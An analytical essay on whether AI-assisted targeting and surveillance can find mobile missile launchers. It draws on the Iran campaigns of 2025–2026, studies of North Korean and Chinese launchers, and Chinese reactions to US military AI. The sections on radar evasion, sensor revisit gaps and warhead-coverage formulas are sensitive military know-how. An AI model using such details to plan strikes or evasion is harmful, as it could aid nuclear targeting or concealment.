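The main American system was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out militants' hideouts in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it worked in this war. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Officers could ask it for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. It then suggested weapons and the unit best placed to strike. After an attack, it could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

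American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Neither Klare nor the officials Klare quotes say how many of these were launchers, or how many launchers human analysts would have missed without the software. Faster targeting also doesn't correct outdated information. On the first day an American missile hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The preliminary military assessment was that intelligence maps did not show that a former part of a military base was now a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part.

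ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that an Israeli system called Tashan identifies launchers immediately after they fire, so that aircraft can destroy them. This can prevent a second launch but not the first, which matters most if the warhead is nuclear. Finding a launcher before it fires is more like the problem described in ynet's *The bots struck at dawn*, where a drone flies for ten hours and records one minute of video with a concealed launcher in it. A tired operator could easily miss that minute, and software is good at catching it. A senior Israeli officer told ynet that strikes on this scale would have been impossible without automated tools. That is plausible, but the officer was talking about coordinating hundreds of actions at once, which is a different task from finding launchers.

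The hunt depended on data from drones and satellites. Large drones are slow and easy to shoot down. They could operate deep inside Iran because the United States had local control of the air, according to FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War*, but it still lost up to 11 of them, though not all to air defences. Iran also shot down an F-15E fighter in early April. The Space Review's *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (2026) argues that satellites deserve most of the credit given to AI, since Maven can only process the data that satellites and drones supply.

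Control of the air cannot fully explain the results of 2025 and 2026, because the coalition had it in 1991 and still failed in its hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers. But AI is only one of several things that changed after 1991. The attackers of 2025 and 2026 also had armed drones that could circle over a tunnel entrance for hours, sharper sensors, and intelligence from years of spying on the bases. Iran had also put most of its launchers in tunnels whose entrances the attackers knew. Two campaigns against the same country are not enough to separate the effects of these changes.

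Differences between regions offer the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. ynet's *Beyond interception* reported that the hunt during the 2025 war was far less effective in central and eastern Iran, where Israel had weaker control of the air and flights were longer. Israel presumably had the same software for the whole country, so the limit in those regions was probably getting drones and aircraft overhead, and better algorithms would not have helped much. In the west, where drones could stay overhead, no published evidence settles whether AI made a large difference or a small one.

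### Why the counts disagree

Israel estimated that Iran had about 500 launchers before the second campaign, some of them fixed, according to Vilches Arguello (2026), in *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*. Two days later The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a week of intensive bombing had hardly changed the total. The main estimates for both campaigns are these:

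| Date | Estimate by | Iran's launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | Israel | More than 120 destroyed, a third of the force | Binnie |
| Early March 2026 | Israel | More than 300 destroyed | CEPA |
| 11 March 2026 | Israel | A third destroyed and a third disabled, about 160 left | Vilches Arguello |
| 12 March 2026 | Israel | About two-thirds destroyed, up from 60% a week earlier | The Express Tribune |
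| 13 March 2026 | Two Western assessments | 60% destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| 2 April 2026 | US intelligence | About half intact, perhaps including buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| 2 April 2026 | Israel | 20–25% operational, leaving out buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early May 2026 | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers still in service | Oman Observer |

A Pentagon spokesman called the report of 2 April "completely wrong", but much of the disagreement is about which launchers to count. A third of 500 is about 167, so Israel's earlier claim of 300 destroyed must have included many launchers that were only damaged or shut in. In April, Israel was counting launchers that could fire at the time, while the Americans may have been counting all that still existed. If their estimates otherwise agreed, between 125 and 150 launchers were intact behind blocked entrances.

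According to Israeli figures, which are roughly consistent with one another, the hunt slowed quickly. It put about 300 launchers out of action in the first week, but at most 60 in the three weeks from 11 March to 2 April, when the number still operational fell from about 160 to between 100 and 125. Launchers seem to have become harder to find as the war went on, probably because the attackers caught the most exposed ones first and the surviving crews became more careful. One expert had told The Irish Times that hiding would instead get harder, because each remaining launcher would have more aircraft chasing it. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in March that Iran might be saving its launchers by firing less and relying more on drones.

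For the same reason, a falling rate of fire is a misleading measure of how many launchers have been destroyed. American officials pointed to a 90 per cent fall in missile attacks, and launches at the United Arab Emirates fell from as many as 165 on the first day to seven on the following Thursday. Iraq's launches also fell steeply in 1991, although no launcher was confirmed destroyed from the air.

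The May assessment of 70 per cent is harder to reconcile with the others. By then Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground sites, so many launchers that Israel had counted as out of action were back in use. If only a third of the launchers had been destroyed by 11 March, close to 70 per cent would have survived, but the bombing continued for another four weeks. If the April estimate of one half already included the buried launchers, digging them out cannot explain a rise to 70 per cent. Iran may have repaired damaged launchers, or the analysts may have decided that their earlier figure was too low. The Washington Post reported in the same month that the CIA's figure was about 75 per cent.

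Decoys and mistaken identity add an error to the count of destroyed launchers that nobody can measure yet. In June 2025, Israel released a video showing the destruction of an old launcher type whose missiles could not reach Israel, possibly one that Iran had left in the open. Commercial satellite images confirm some of the kills in 2026. For example, the Alma Center's *Major Iranian Ballistic Missile Bases Sustain Critical Damage in Latest 48 Hours* (2026) counts at least three launchers destroyed above ground at the Hajiabad base. The kills confirmed this way fall far short of the figure of 300.

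Early in the war, Hoffmann judged that the launcher hunt was working, but in May Secretary of Defense Rock described it as a repeat of the failed Scud hunt of 1991. Both are partly right, because the campaign was much better at keeping launchers from firing for a few weeks than at destroying them. Secretary of Defense Rock concedes that a survival rate of 75 per cent could mean either that the launchers were very hard to hit or that the attackers put comparatively little effort into hitting them.

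Later estimates cover missiles, not launchers. In November 2026 American intelligence put Iran's stock at between 1,500 and 2,500, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Officials had low confidence even in that range because it is hard to track what Iran has in storage. Software cannot count missiles stored inside mountains, and the estimate spans 1,000 missiles even though Iran must be among the most closely watched countries in the world.

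### What would carry over to a nuclear rival

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, each with one nuclear missile, and an attacker destroys the same share of them as estimated for Iran. Destroying half would leave 50 launchers, and destroying two-thirds would leave 33. If the May assessment is right, about 70 would be left. Such an attack would count as a great success against conventional missiles, but retaliation with the surviving nuclear missiles would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

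The timing is even worse for an attacker than the totals, because it would have to destroy a nuclear state's launchers before they could fire. Israel and the United States needed 12 days to put two-thirds of Iran's launchers out of action, and Hoffmann estimates that Iran fired 600 to 700 ballistic missiles in the first six days. Israel came closest to stopping launches in advance at the start of the June 2025 war, when it achieved surprise, killed the missile force's commanders and sabotaged launchers from inside the country. Iran still fired about 200 missiles at Israel on the first night.

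Better air defences would make the hunt harder still. Waiting over a tunnel entrance for a launcher to appear requires control of the air, and *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the United States could not count on that in a war with China. Gaining control would mean bombing radars and missile batteries first, which could convince a nuclear rival that an attack on its deterrent had begun while most of its launchers could still fire. China could also jam or attack the satellites that Maven depends on. A larger country would also be harder to watch. Secretary of Defense Rock doubts that the United States has enough drones to watch even a fraction of Iran's missile areas, and China is about six times as large as Iran and Russia about ten times.

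However, a hunt for a nuclear rival's launchers might go better than the 1991 Scud hunt. The coalition improvised that hunt because its commanders had thought Scuds militarily unimportant and had not planned to search for mobile ones. CSIS cites a 2014 argument by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to nuclear targeting because the stakes and the intelligence were so different. A state that seriously wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would probably prepare for years, as Israel did, and do everything it could to find and destroy the launchers.

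The attacker could also use nuclear weapons, which changes how to read the Iranian figures. If half of a force survives, the attacker may have found everything and destroyed half of it (a low *k*), or found half and destroyed all of that (a low *f*). Britzky and colleagues' sources mention both problems in Iran, but they give the tunnels as a primary reason. The attackers knew which mountain most of those launchers were in but lacked the bombs to reach them. Nuclear warheads would be much more effective against such a base, so Iran's 70 per cent figure should give little reassurance to a nuclear state that keeps its launchers in tunnels with known entrances. The danger to launchers scattered over a large road network and protected by working air defences is probably lower than the Iranian campaigns suggest.

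Iran's response between the two wars may be the most worrying part of the record. After losing its missile commanders in one bunker in 2025, it decentralised the authority to fire. Hoffmann thinks that in 2026 small units carried out pre-approved plans and sometimes acted on their own initiative. Iran did this mainly because its leaders were easy to kill, and only partly, if at all, because its launchers were easy to find. Still, it is a case of a state under threat delegating launch authority, which strategists fear a nuclear state might also do. Missiles fired on a local officer's initiative made little difference to a conventional war already under way, but a single nuclear launch could turn such a war nuclear.

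## Estimates of whether mobile nuclear missiles can be tracked

Nobody has hunted a nuclear state's mobile launchers in a war, so estimates of how well it would work rely on calculation. The published figures appear to differ widely. In one estimate, 97 per cent of North Korea's roads are within view of American drones. In another, a radar satellite has about a one-in-four chance of seeing a Chinese launcher on a well-chosen road.

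Much of the gap between the estimates comes from differences in what was calculated. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) calculates how much of a country's road network sensors can see. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) calculates whether satellites could follow one launcher without losing it. An attacker would need to do both, and would also need to tell launchers from other trucks on the road.

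### How much of North Korea's road network sensors can see

Lieber and Press chose North Korea because a conventional war there might push the United States and South Korea to try to destroy its nuclear weapons. They assume that North Korea has a small force of nuclear missiles on launchers, keeps the launchers in hardened shelters in peacetime, and plans to send some out in a conflict. Before the war, American intelligence would learn where the garrisons are, which routes the launchers use and how the units communicate. During the war, some sensors would search large areas for possible launchers, and higher-resolution sensors would then identify them.

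Radar satellites would do much of the wide-area searching. Until recently their radar could not image moving targets, but newer processing can detect a moving vehicle by the slight change in the frequency of its echo. Lieber and Press assume that a satellite can do this for truck-sized vehicles across a strip 150 kilometres wide. A strip of that width centred on a garrison contains every road that a launcher could reach in two hours at 40 kilometres an hour. They take the width from a 2015 study that used the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 to find ships, and one of its authors told them that the technique should also work for trucks. That is a reasonable guess, but land is a more cluttered background than the sea.

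They then combined a digital map of North Korea's roads with terrain data to calculate which stretches of road the mountains would hide from a satellite at each position. A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the peninsula could view 90 per cent of the roads on average, and a typical satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. Lieber and Press counted 20 military and intelligence radar satellites belonging to the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel. If all five countries shared their data, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes, but Lieber and Press admit that the agreements and technology for sharing such sensitive images during a war may not exist. The six American satellites alone would make about 15 passes a day, or one every 96 minutes on average.

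Drones would fill the gaps between passes. The model uses the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that would stay outside North Korean airspace, and stealth drones that would fly inside it.

| Sensors | Main assumptions | Roads covered |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Pass within 1,500 km | 90% on average, during a pass |
| Global Hawks on four orbits | 80 km outside the country, 240 km radar range | 54% |
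| Stealth drones on four orbits | Five minutes to reach a suspected launcher, 50 km sensor range | 84% |
| Both kinds of drone | As above | 97% |

Keeping stealth drones on all four orbits would take at least 12 aircraft, before any losses to air defences. Other sensors would have to narrow the search area first, because to search a large area, the drones would have to fly high, which would expose them to enemy radar.

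Lieber and Press conclude that North Korean crews would struggle to use the roads undetected, and that states can no longer assume that hiding will protect their missiles. But they call intelligence on mobile targets the biggest remaining obstacle to a successful counterforce strike, and do not claim that the United States could find every launcher.

The 97 per cent refers to visible roads, whereas *f* in the survival formula is the share of launchers that an attacker would find. Even on a visible road, the attacker must detect the launcher, identify it and keep track of it until a weapon arrives. If, for illustration, each of these three steps works 90 per cent of the time, *f* is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.71, and this applies only to launchers that are out on the roads.

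Searching roads would not find a launcher hidden in a tunnel. At the Sangnam-ni missile base, CSIS describes a hardened drive-through shelter and what is probably an underground facility further up the valley. If a crew came out and fired within ten minutes, as Iranian crews could from prepared sites, satellites passing every 24 minutes would miss the whole event 58 per cent of the time. A drone watching the entrance would be much more likely to detect the launcher, if the drone survived.

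It has also become harder to describe North Korea's missile force as small. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and reports preparations to build many more. An attacker who could not tell which missiles were nuclear would have to target all of them, so the launchers with conventional missiles would act as decoys.

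### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes after its last sighting could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the radius is 20 kilometres and the area is about 1,257 square kilometres, four times as large.

Li calculated how many warheads it would take to cover such an area in an attack on the DF-31, a Chinese long-range missile carried on a truck small enough for ordinary roads. Li assumed that China had 20 launchers, all moving, and that the United States knew every launcher's position when it attacked. A missile from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in 14 minutes, and in that time a launcher moving at *v* kilometres an hour could get up to *R* = 0.23*v* kilometres from its known position.

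China had 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre on average. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres, so it covers 5.75 kilometres of road. The number of warheads needed to cover every road in the circle is

*n* = 0.17 × π*R*² / 5.75 ≈ 0.0049*v*²

The attacker would need 2 warheads for each launcher moving at 20 kilometres an hour, 8 at 40, and 40 at 90, a speed that would be technically difficult for such a heavy vehicle. Where roads are so dense that the attacker has to cover the whole circle, the numbers roughly double. Even at 80 warheads each, 20 launchers would require 1,600, slightly fewer than the 1,632 warheads of this type that the United States then had on its submarines. Li concluded that movement alone could not save two dozen launchers once the enemy had found them.

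However, the number of warheads needed per launcher depends heavily on how recent the last sighting is. If it is already 15 minutes old when the attacker fires, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour has 29 minutes to get away, and the same formula gives about 35 warheads instead of 8. If the sighting is 24 minutes old, the formula gives about 60, so 20 launchers would require about 1,200 warheads. China's arsenal is also now much larger than the one Li considered.

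### Following one launcher across China

If launchers cannot outrun warheads, they have to avoid being found, so Li's other calculation was about tracking. The United States was planning a group of 21 radar satellites, about 1,000 kilometres up, to follow moving vehicles. Li assumed that they could watch any point outside the polar regions continuously, with each satellite covering it for 13 minutes before the next took over. This assumption was generous, because a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study, cited by Fetter and Sankaran, estimated that the same number of satellites could observe fairly fast-moving targets only 40 to 67 per cent of the time, even on the most optimistic assumptions.

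A launcher could escape detection in several ways, such as driving close to buildings. A row of three-storey buildings, 10 metres high and 3 metres from the truck, blocks the radar until the satellite is 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the satellite is too close to overhead to detect moving vehicles. This leaves 19 degrees out of about 80 in which the radar can detect the truck, or a chance of roughly one in four. The chance of detection is slightly higher beside steep hills and almost zero on roads with trees on both sides.

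The radar also detects only movement towards or away from it. A truck crossing its line of sight at a right angle looks like part of the ground. Li calculated that a launcher driving in a straight line at 20 kilometres an hour could vanish for between 36 and 100 seconds, long enough to cover 200 to 560 metres. On an empty road this hardly matters, because the radar can detect the truck again. But if the launcher turns at a busy junction, the radar may detect several trucks on the other side, with nothing to show which one it had been tracking.

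Li assumed a radar that could detect movement of 2.4 kilometres an hour along its line of sight. RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. If 8 kilometres an hour is the slowest movement it can detect, it would miss a launcher travelling at 20 kilometres an hour whenever the launcher's heading was within about 24 degrees of a right angle to the line of sight, compared with 7 degrees in Li's calculation.

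China could also put a flat-sided metal box over the launcher to deflect most of the radar pulse away from the satellite. The strength of a radar echo is measured as an area, and Li assumed 10 square metres for an ordinary launcher. Weaker echoes shorten each satellite's range, so the United States would need more satellites for the same coverage. It would need 50 if the box cut the echo to 2 square metres, 200 at 0.2 square metres, and 2,139 at the theoretical limit of 0.01. Li concluded that the planned system could not follow launchers continuously if China took simple countermeasures.

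Roadside obstacles explain part of the disagreement with Lieber and Press, whose terrain model includes mountains but not rows of trees or shops. A satellite 700 kilometres up and 1,500 kilometres away is only about 17 degrees above the horizon, far too low to see over the buildings Li describes. It would have to pass within about 500 kilometres, and only a third of the usable passes would come that close. On a road with buildings on both sides, the 24-minute gap would stretch to more than an hour. Most North Korean roads presumably don't have buildings like these, but a missile crew can choose roads that do.

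Most of the disagreement is about the difference between seeing a launcher and tracking it. If each satellite has a 24 per cent chance of seeing a launcher, and the chances are independent, five successive satellites have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of all seeing it. The conflicting estimates can therefore both be right. An attacker with a weapon close by may need only one sighting, but one who wants to know where every launcher is before starting a war needs something much closer to continuous tracking.

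*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of whole nuclear exchanges to estimate China's ability to retaliate after a hypothetical first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984, and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured. This supports the view that real arsenals can be vulnerable, but Wu infers that China needs very little to feel that its deterrent works. Wu's earlier paper, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explains that China relies on keeping its enemy from being confident of a completely successful strike.

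By that standard, tracking can improve a great deal before deterrence fails. But in a crisis, an attacker who believes war is coming may accept retaliation from two surviving launchers to avoid an attack by all twenty.

### Picking launchers out of traffic

None of these calculations fully accounts for trucks that are not launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other trucks on its roads, and a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) detects 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other trucks. Because launchers are so rare, it returns 99 true detections and 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are right.

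The table shows how this changes with other illustrative assumptions.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two looks with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two looks, half of the false alarms repeat | 98 | 500 | 16% |
| One look, only 10,000 other trucks in the search area | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| One look, 40 launchers in tunnels | 59 | 1,000 | 6% |
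| Two independent looks, 300 good decoys | 98 | 295 | 25% |
| One look in unfamiliar conditions (80% caught, 1% wrongly flagged) | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

A second look would remove almost all false alarms if its errors were independent of the first look's, but they often won't be. A crane lorry that resembles a launcher in one radar image will probably resemble one in the next. A different kind of sensor helps more, because a lorry with the right shape is unlikely to send the right radio signals as well. Good decoys are designed to fool the second look too. They cause few of the false alarms at first, when most come from ordinary lorries, but nearly all of those that remain after the lorries have been ruled out.

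Narrowing the search is at least as valuable as improving the algorithm. If analysts already know that the launchers stay near certain garrisons, they can ignore 99 per cent of the country's trucks. This is why Lieber and Press put so much weight on peacetime intelligence. A launcher that leaves its usual area gains distance and also forces analysts to consider all the other trucks again.

The last row matters most for AI because a classifier trained on peacetime images may do worse in a war. Fetter and Sankaran stress that it would also have to handle changes such as a new viewing angle. The fall in launchers detected, from 99 to 80 per cent, has a limited effect. The rise in false alarms from 0.1 to 1 per cent is much worse, because it applies to a million trucks. A high score on a set of test images is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would search a country, unless the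 test also measured very small false-alarm rates under realistic conditions.

Checking false alarms also takes time. If stealth drones checked one alert per orbit every five minutes, drones on four orbits would check 48 an hour. Checking 1,099 alerts would take about 23 hours, by which time the launchers could be far from where they were detected. Narrowing the search to 109 alerts would cut this to a little over two hours, which is still long enough for a launcher to drive 80 kilometres.

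An attacker might strike without checking whether an alert is correct. Lieber and Press note that if North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, a large vehicle on a road near a missile garrison might be enough to trigger a strike. The share of strikes that hit launchers would then equal the share of alerts that are correct. At 9 per cent, ten out of every eleven strikes would hit other trucks.

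### Cheaper satellites and shorter gaps

Li thought the United States could not afford the hundreds of satellites it would need to track disguised launchers. That was a fair judgement in 2007, when the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of designing and building 21 radar satellites at $33 billion to $46 billion and estimated that running them for 20 years would cost about as much again. Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. Besides ICEYE, which had launched 18 by the time Fetter and Sankaran wrote, at least four companies have announced constellations of small radar satellites that cost less than $15 million each.

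ICEYE's small satellites have much weaker radars, whose power multiplied by antenna area is about a hundredth of the figure for the satellites in the 2007 study. In Li's equation, a radar that is 100 times weaker needs an echo 100 times stronger to keep the same coverage. Finding an ordinary launcher with small satellites is therefore as hard as finding a launcher with an echo of 0.1 square metres with large ones. Li's figures imply that this would take roughly 300 satellites, which would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion at ICEYE's prices.

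This rough estimate assumes that Li's satellites were about as powerful as those in the 2007 study, and that cheap satellites can detect moving vehicles. Detecting them from orbit is particularly hard because the satellite's own speed changes the echo far more than the truck's does. A metal box over the launcher would defeat many of these small radars. Still, price is no longer a strong reason to think that nobody will build such a system. More satellites would also help with the trees and buildings that Li considers, since one satellite would more often be high enough in the sky to see over them.

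Governments are also adding satellites. Yang's *A Quick Look at North Korea* describes a South Korean plan to have five reconnaissance satellites in orbit by 2025, four of them with radar, to look at chosen points in North Korea every two hours. Lieber and Press's 150-kilometre strip also covers two hours of driving, so a launcher that left its garrison just after one pass would still be inside the strip at the next, though by then it would be mixed in with other traffic.

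China launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to use space for military surveillance and targeting, according to Fetter and Sankaran. The US Space Development Agency is also building large groups of small satellites. Both countries want them mainly for conventional war, but that gives little reassurance to a rival with mobile nuclear missiles.

### The argument over Lieber and Press

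Critics have mostly accepted that sensors are improving but disputed how vulnerable this makes mobile launchers. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, warns that readers could easily overestimate that vulnerability, because Lieber and Press say only in a footnote that their North Korean results do not apply directly to China or Russia. These countries are larger, with different terrain, bigger arsenals and better air defences. Lieber and Press add in the footnote that Chinese and Russian forces are also becoming more vulnerable, though more slowly, but their article contains no comparable calculation for either country.

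Ludvik also points out that strong states have considered disarming small nuclear powers before, and that none of those crises ended in an attack. Allies, norms, geography and fear of conventional retaliation helped to prevent one, so a higher *f* would weaken one of several restraints.

Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in a 2018 letter that improving technology does not by itself mean that "a dramatically new era is dawning". They wanted much stronger evidence before accepting that arms reductions had become unwise or that arms racing was nearly inevitable. In the MIT thesis *Hide and Seek* (2022), MacDonald writes that the contest between survivable arsenals and the weapons that threaten them began with the nuclear age, and that new technology and politics have reopened it. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît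 Pelopidas made the narrower objection that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines.

In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, doubted that the United States could reliably combine so much data and get it to the right people in time. He also expected North Korea to find countermeasures to whatever the Americans developed.

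Lieber and Press had anticipated the point about countermeasures. They argue that the country searching for missiles is usually richer than the one hiding them, and that solving one problem often creates another. Launchers that stay away from the coast to avoid Global Hawk drones are concentrated in a smaller area inland. Crews that stop using their radios are harder to locate, but an attacker can more easily cut them off from their commanders. Strengthening air defences can reveal which sites are worth defending. The country hiding the missiles also has to defeat every sensor it faces, including any it does not know about.

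Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that critics tend to focus on the weaknesses of early versions of a technology and to model each new sensor alone. In practice, militaries use many sensors together, place them where the enemy has to pass, and practise by tracking the enemy's patrols. Press accepts that early algorithms were easy to fool, but expects them to improve as they train on more examples of real launchers and submarines.

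This is a fair criticism of Li, who tested one group of satellites against a launcher whose crew knew how to avoid them. But combining sensors helps only where any one of them is enough. A drone may detect a launcher that a satellite misses, but detection, identification, tracking and attack all have to succeed. Adding steps or handing data between agencies creates more chances to fail, which is what worried Lewis. In Iran, the attackers had satellites, drones and control of the air, and still left many launchers intact.

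Press concedes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure precisely how survivable a rival's forces are, but thinks the direction of change is clear. That seems right for sensors, though the direction is less clear for the contest as a whole because the forces hiding the missiles are changing too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, so an estimate that assumes one of them stays fixed will go out of date quickly.

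North Korea may already be adapting. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) argues that the war has strengthened the case for North Korea to bury and disperse its missiles, and might also lead it to use nuclear weapons sooner. With more tunnels, launchers would spend less time on the roads, so the 97 per cent road coverage would matter less. But the tunnel entrances would be fixed, and American intelligence would have years of peacetime to look for them.

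## How China is responding to the prospect of American AI detection

China is a good test of Geist and Lohn's claim that a tracking system can be destabilising even if rivals only believe it works. Outsiders cannot tell how well American AI can find Chinese missiles, but Chinese researchers often write about the possibility, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. It is hard to tell whether fear of detection caused any of that growth.

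### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of The New York Times, reported these warnings on 23 November 2026 after reviewing more than 100 recent Chinese studies, and *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his findings. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the risks are a major concern in Beijing, and Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

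Ding and Jiang's article on American military AI and strategic stability, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), is one of the more detailed Chinese studies. They describe stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, and software that turns the data into a constantly updated picture of where mobile missiles are and how they patrol. They also expect AI to improve American missile defences, so that fewer of the missiles that survived a first strike would get through. Both changes would give the United States more reason to strike first.

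Much of Ding and Jiang's evidence is American. They take the sensor-dropping drones from an article by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, and they cite a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon project to find hidden nuclear missiles. They also use the example of a University of Missouri team that trained a neural network to spot suspected Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in satellite images, which is much easier than following a moving launcher. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) finds that Chinese studies in general draw on Western writing about AI. An American article that exaggerates what AI can do could therefore alarm Chinese researchers as much as an accurate one.

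Saalman also describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which argued that AI could cause trouble by making a state's retaliation less credible, even without destroying its ability to retaliate. Requiring retaliation to stay credible is a more demanding standard than the one Wu attributes to China, which requires only that an enemy cannot be confident of complete success. The Tsinghua report suggested that a threatened state could attack or deceive the enemy's sensors, or use neural networks to generate false data. It warned that these measures could lead to miscalculation and accidental escalation.

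Not all Chinese experts are so worried. The same Tsinghua report said that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other, and that states could harden their silos to compensate for better detection. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2020 Chinese article that questioned whether drones could find launchers in mountain caves or destroy reinforced silos with conventional weapons. Other Chinese analysts quoted in China Brief fear instead that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear weapons systems, and Liu and Li (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, expect AI to weaken deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace.

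A review of studies about AI will naturally find many authors who worry about it. Such a review is good evidence that the fear is common among Chinese researchers, but it can't show how the fear compares with their other worries or whether China's leaders share it.

### The 90-second claim

Buckley's review cites two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing who wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Ding and Jiang cite a similar reduction, from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds in a Carnegie Mellon University project, but they use it to illustrate how fast battlefield command in general is becoming.

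Faster American decisions would reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher, because the launcher would have less time to move. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an American submarine-launched missile takes 14 minutes to arrive. By Li's formula, covering every road the launcher could have reached would take between 35 and 80 warheads if the Americans decide 15 to 30 minutes after their last sighting, but 10 if they decide after 90 seconds.

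That probably overstates the benefit of AI, because a president planning a first strike could decide in advance and wait for the launchers' latest positions, so the delay would be short even without AI. Faster decisions also don't help find a launcher or shorten the missile's flight. The claim is more worrying as a sign of what Chinese officers may expect in a crisis, because if they think their rival can act within 90 seconds, they may feel they have to act quickly too.

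### What China has built

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) says that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, fewer than half of them on missiles that could reach the American mainland. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the current total at about 600, slightly below the commonly cited figure of 620, with more in production. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

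Since 2020 China has also built about 320 missile silos in three desert fields. Silos are hard to hide, but a state that no longer trusted its mobile launchers to stay hidden might reasonably build them for two reasons. First, destroying them would take many warheads. If each American warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, firing two at each would leave only about three of the 320 intact, but it would use 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. Second, China could launch the missiles before the warheads landed, in which case the silos would not need to survive. Russia seems to have put its large missiles in silos for the same reasons.

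But the dates make it unlikely that AI was the original reason. Zhang concludes that China set the scale of its new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. A more general fear of American sensors and precision weapons could have influenced the decision, but Chinese experts had held that fear for decades without persuading their leaders to build a large arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) attributes the change to the leaders, who used to have other priorities and see no immediate external threat.

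Better surveillance may also have encouraged the growth of China's arsenal by making weapons easier to count. Li writes in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that China's old arsenal was so small that it could hardly have survived an attack, so China relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping rivals unsure how many weapons it had. Satellites that can count silos and launchers make a small arsenal much harder to hide, so a state that has one may decide to build more weapons.

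### Launching before the warheads land

China has traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) concludes that China is probably moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese writers call early warning counterstrike. China is thought to have three early-warning satellites and has large radars at several sites. American intelligence reported in 2024 that it was preparing some of its new silos for launch on warning. China has historically stored warheads apart from their missiles, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that it had mounted about 24 warheads on missiles.

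The idea of launching before an enemy's warheads explode predates the fear of AI. A Chinese military textbook described it in 2013, and a government white paper called for better early warning in 2015. Another white paper, from November 2025, lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities that China is building. According to Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, it was also the first to include a chapter on governing fields such as space, cyberspace and AI. The chapter shows that China's leaders take AI seriously, but not that they are changing their nuclear forces because of it.

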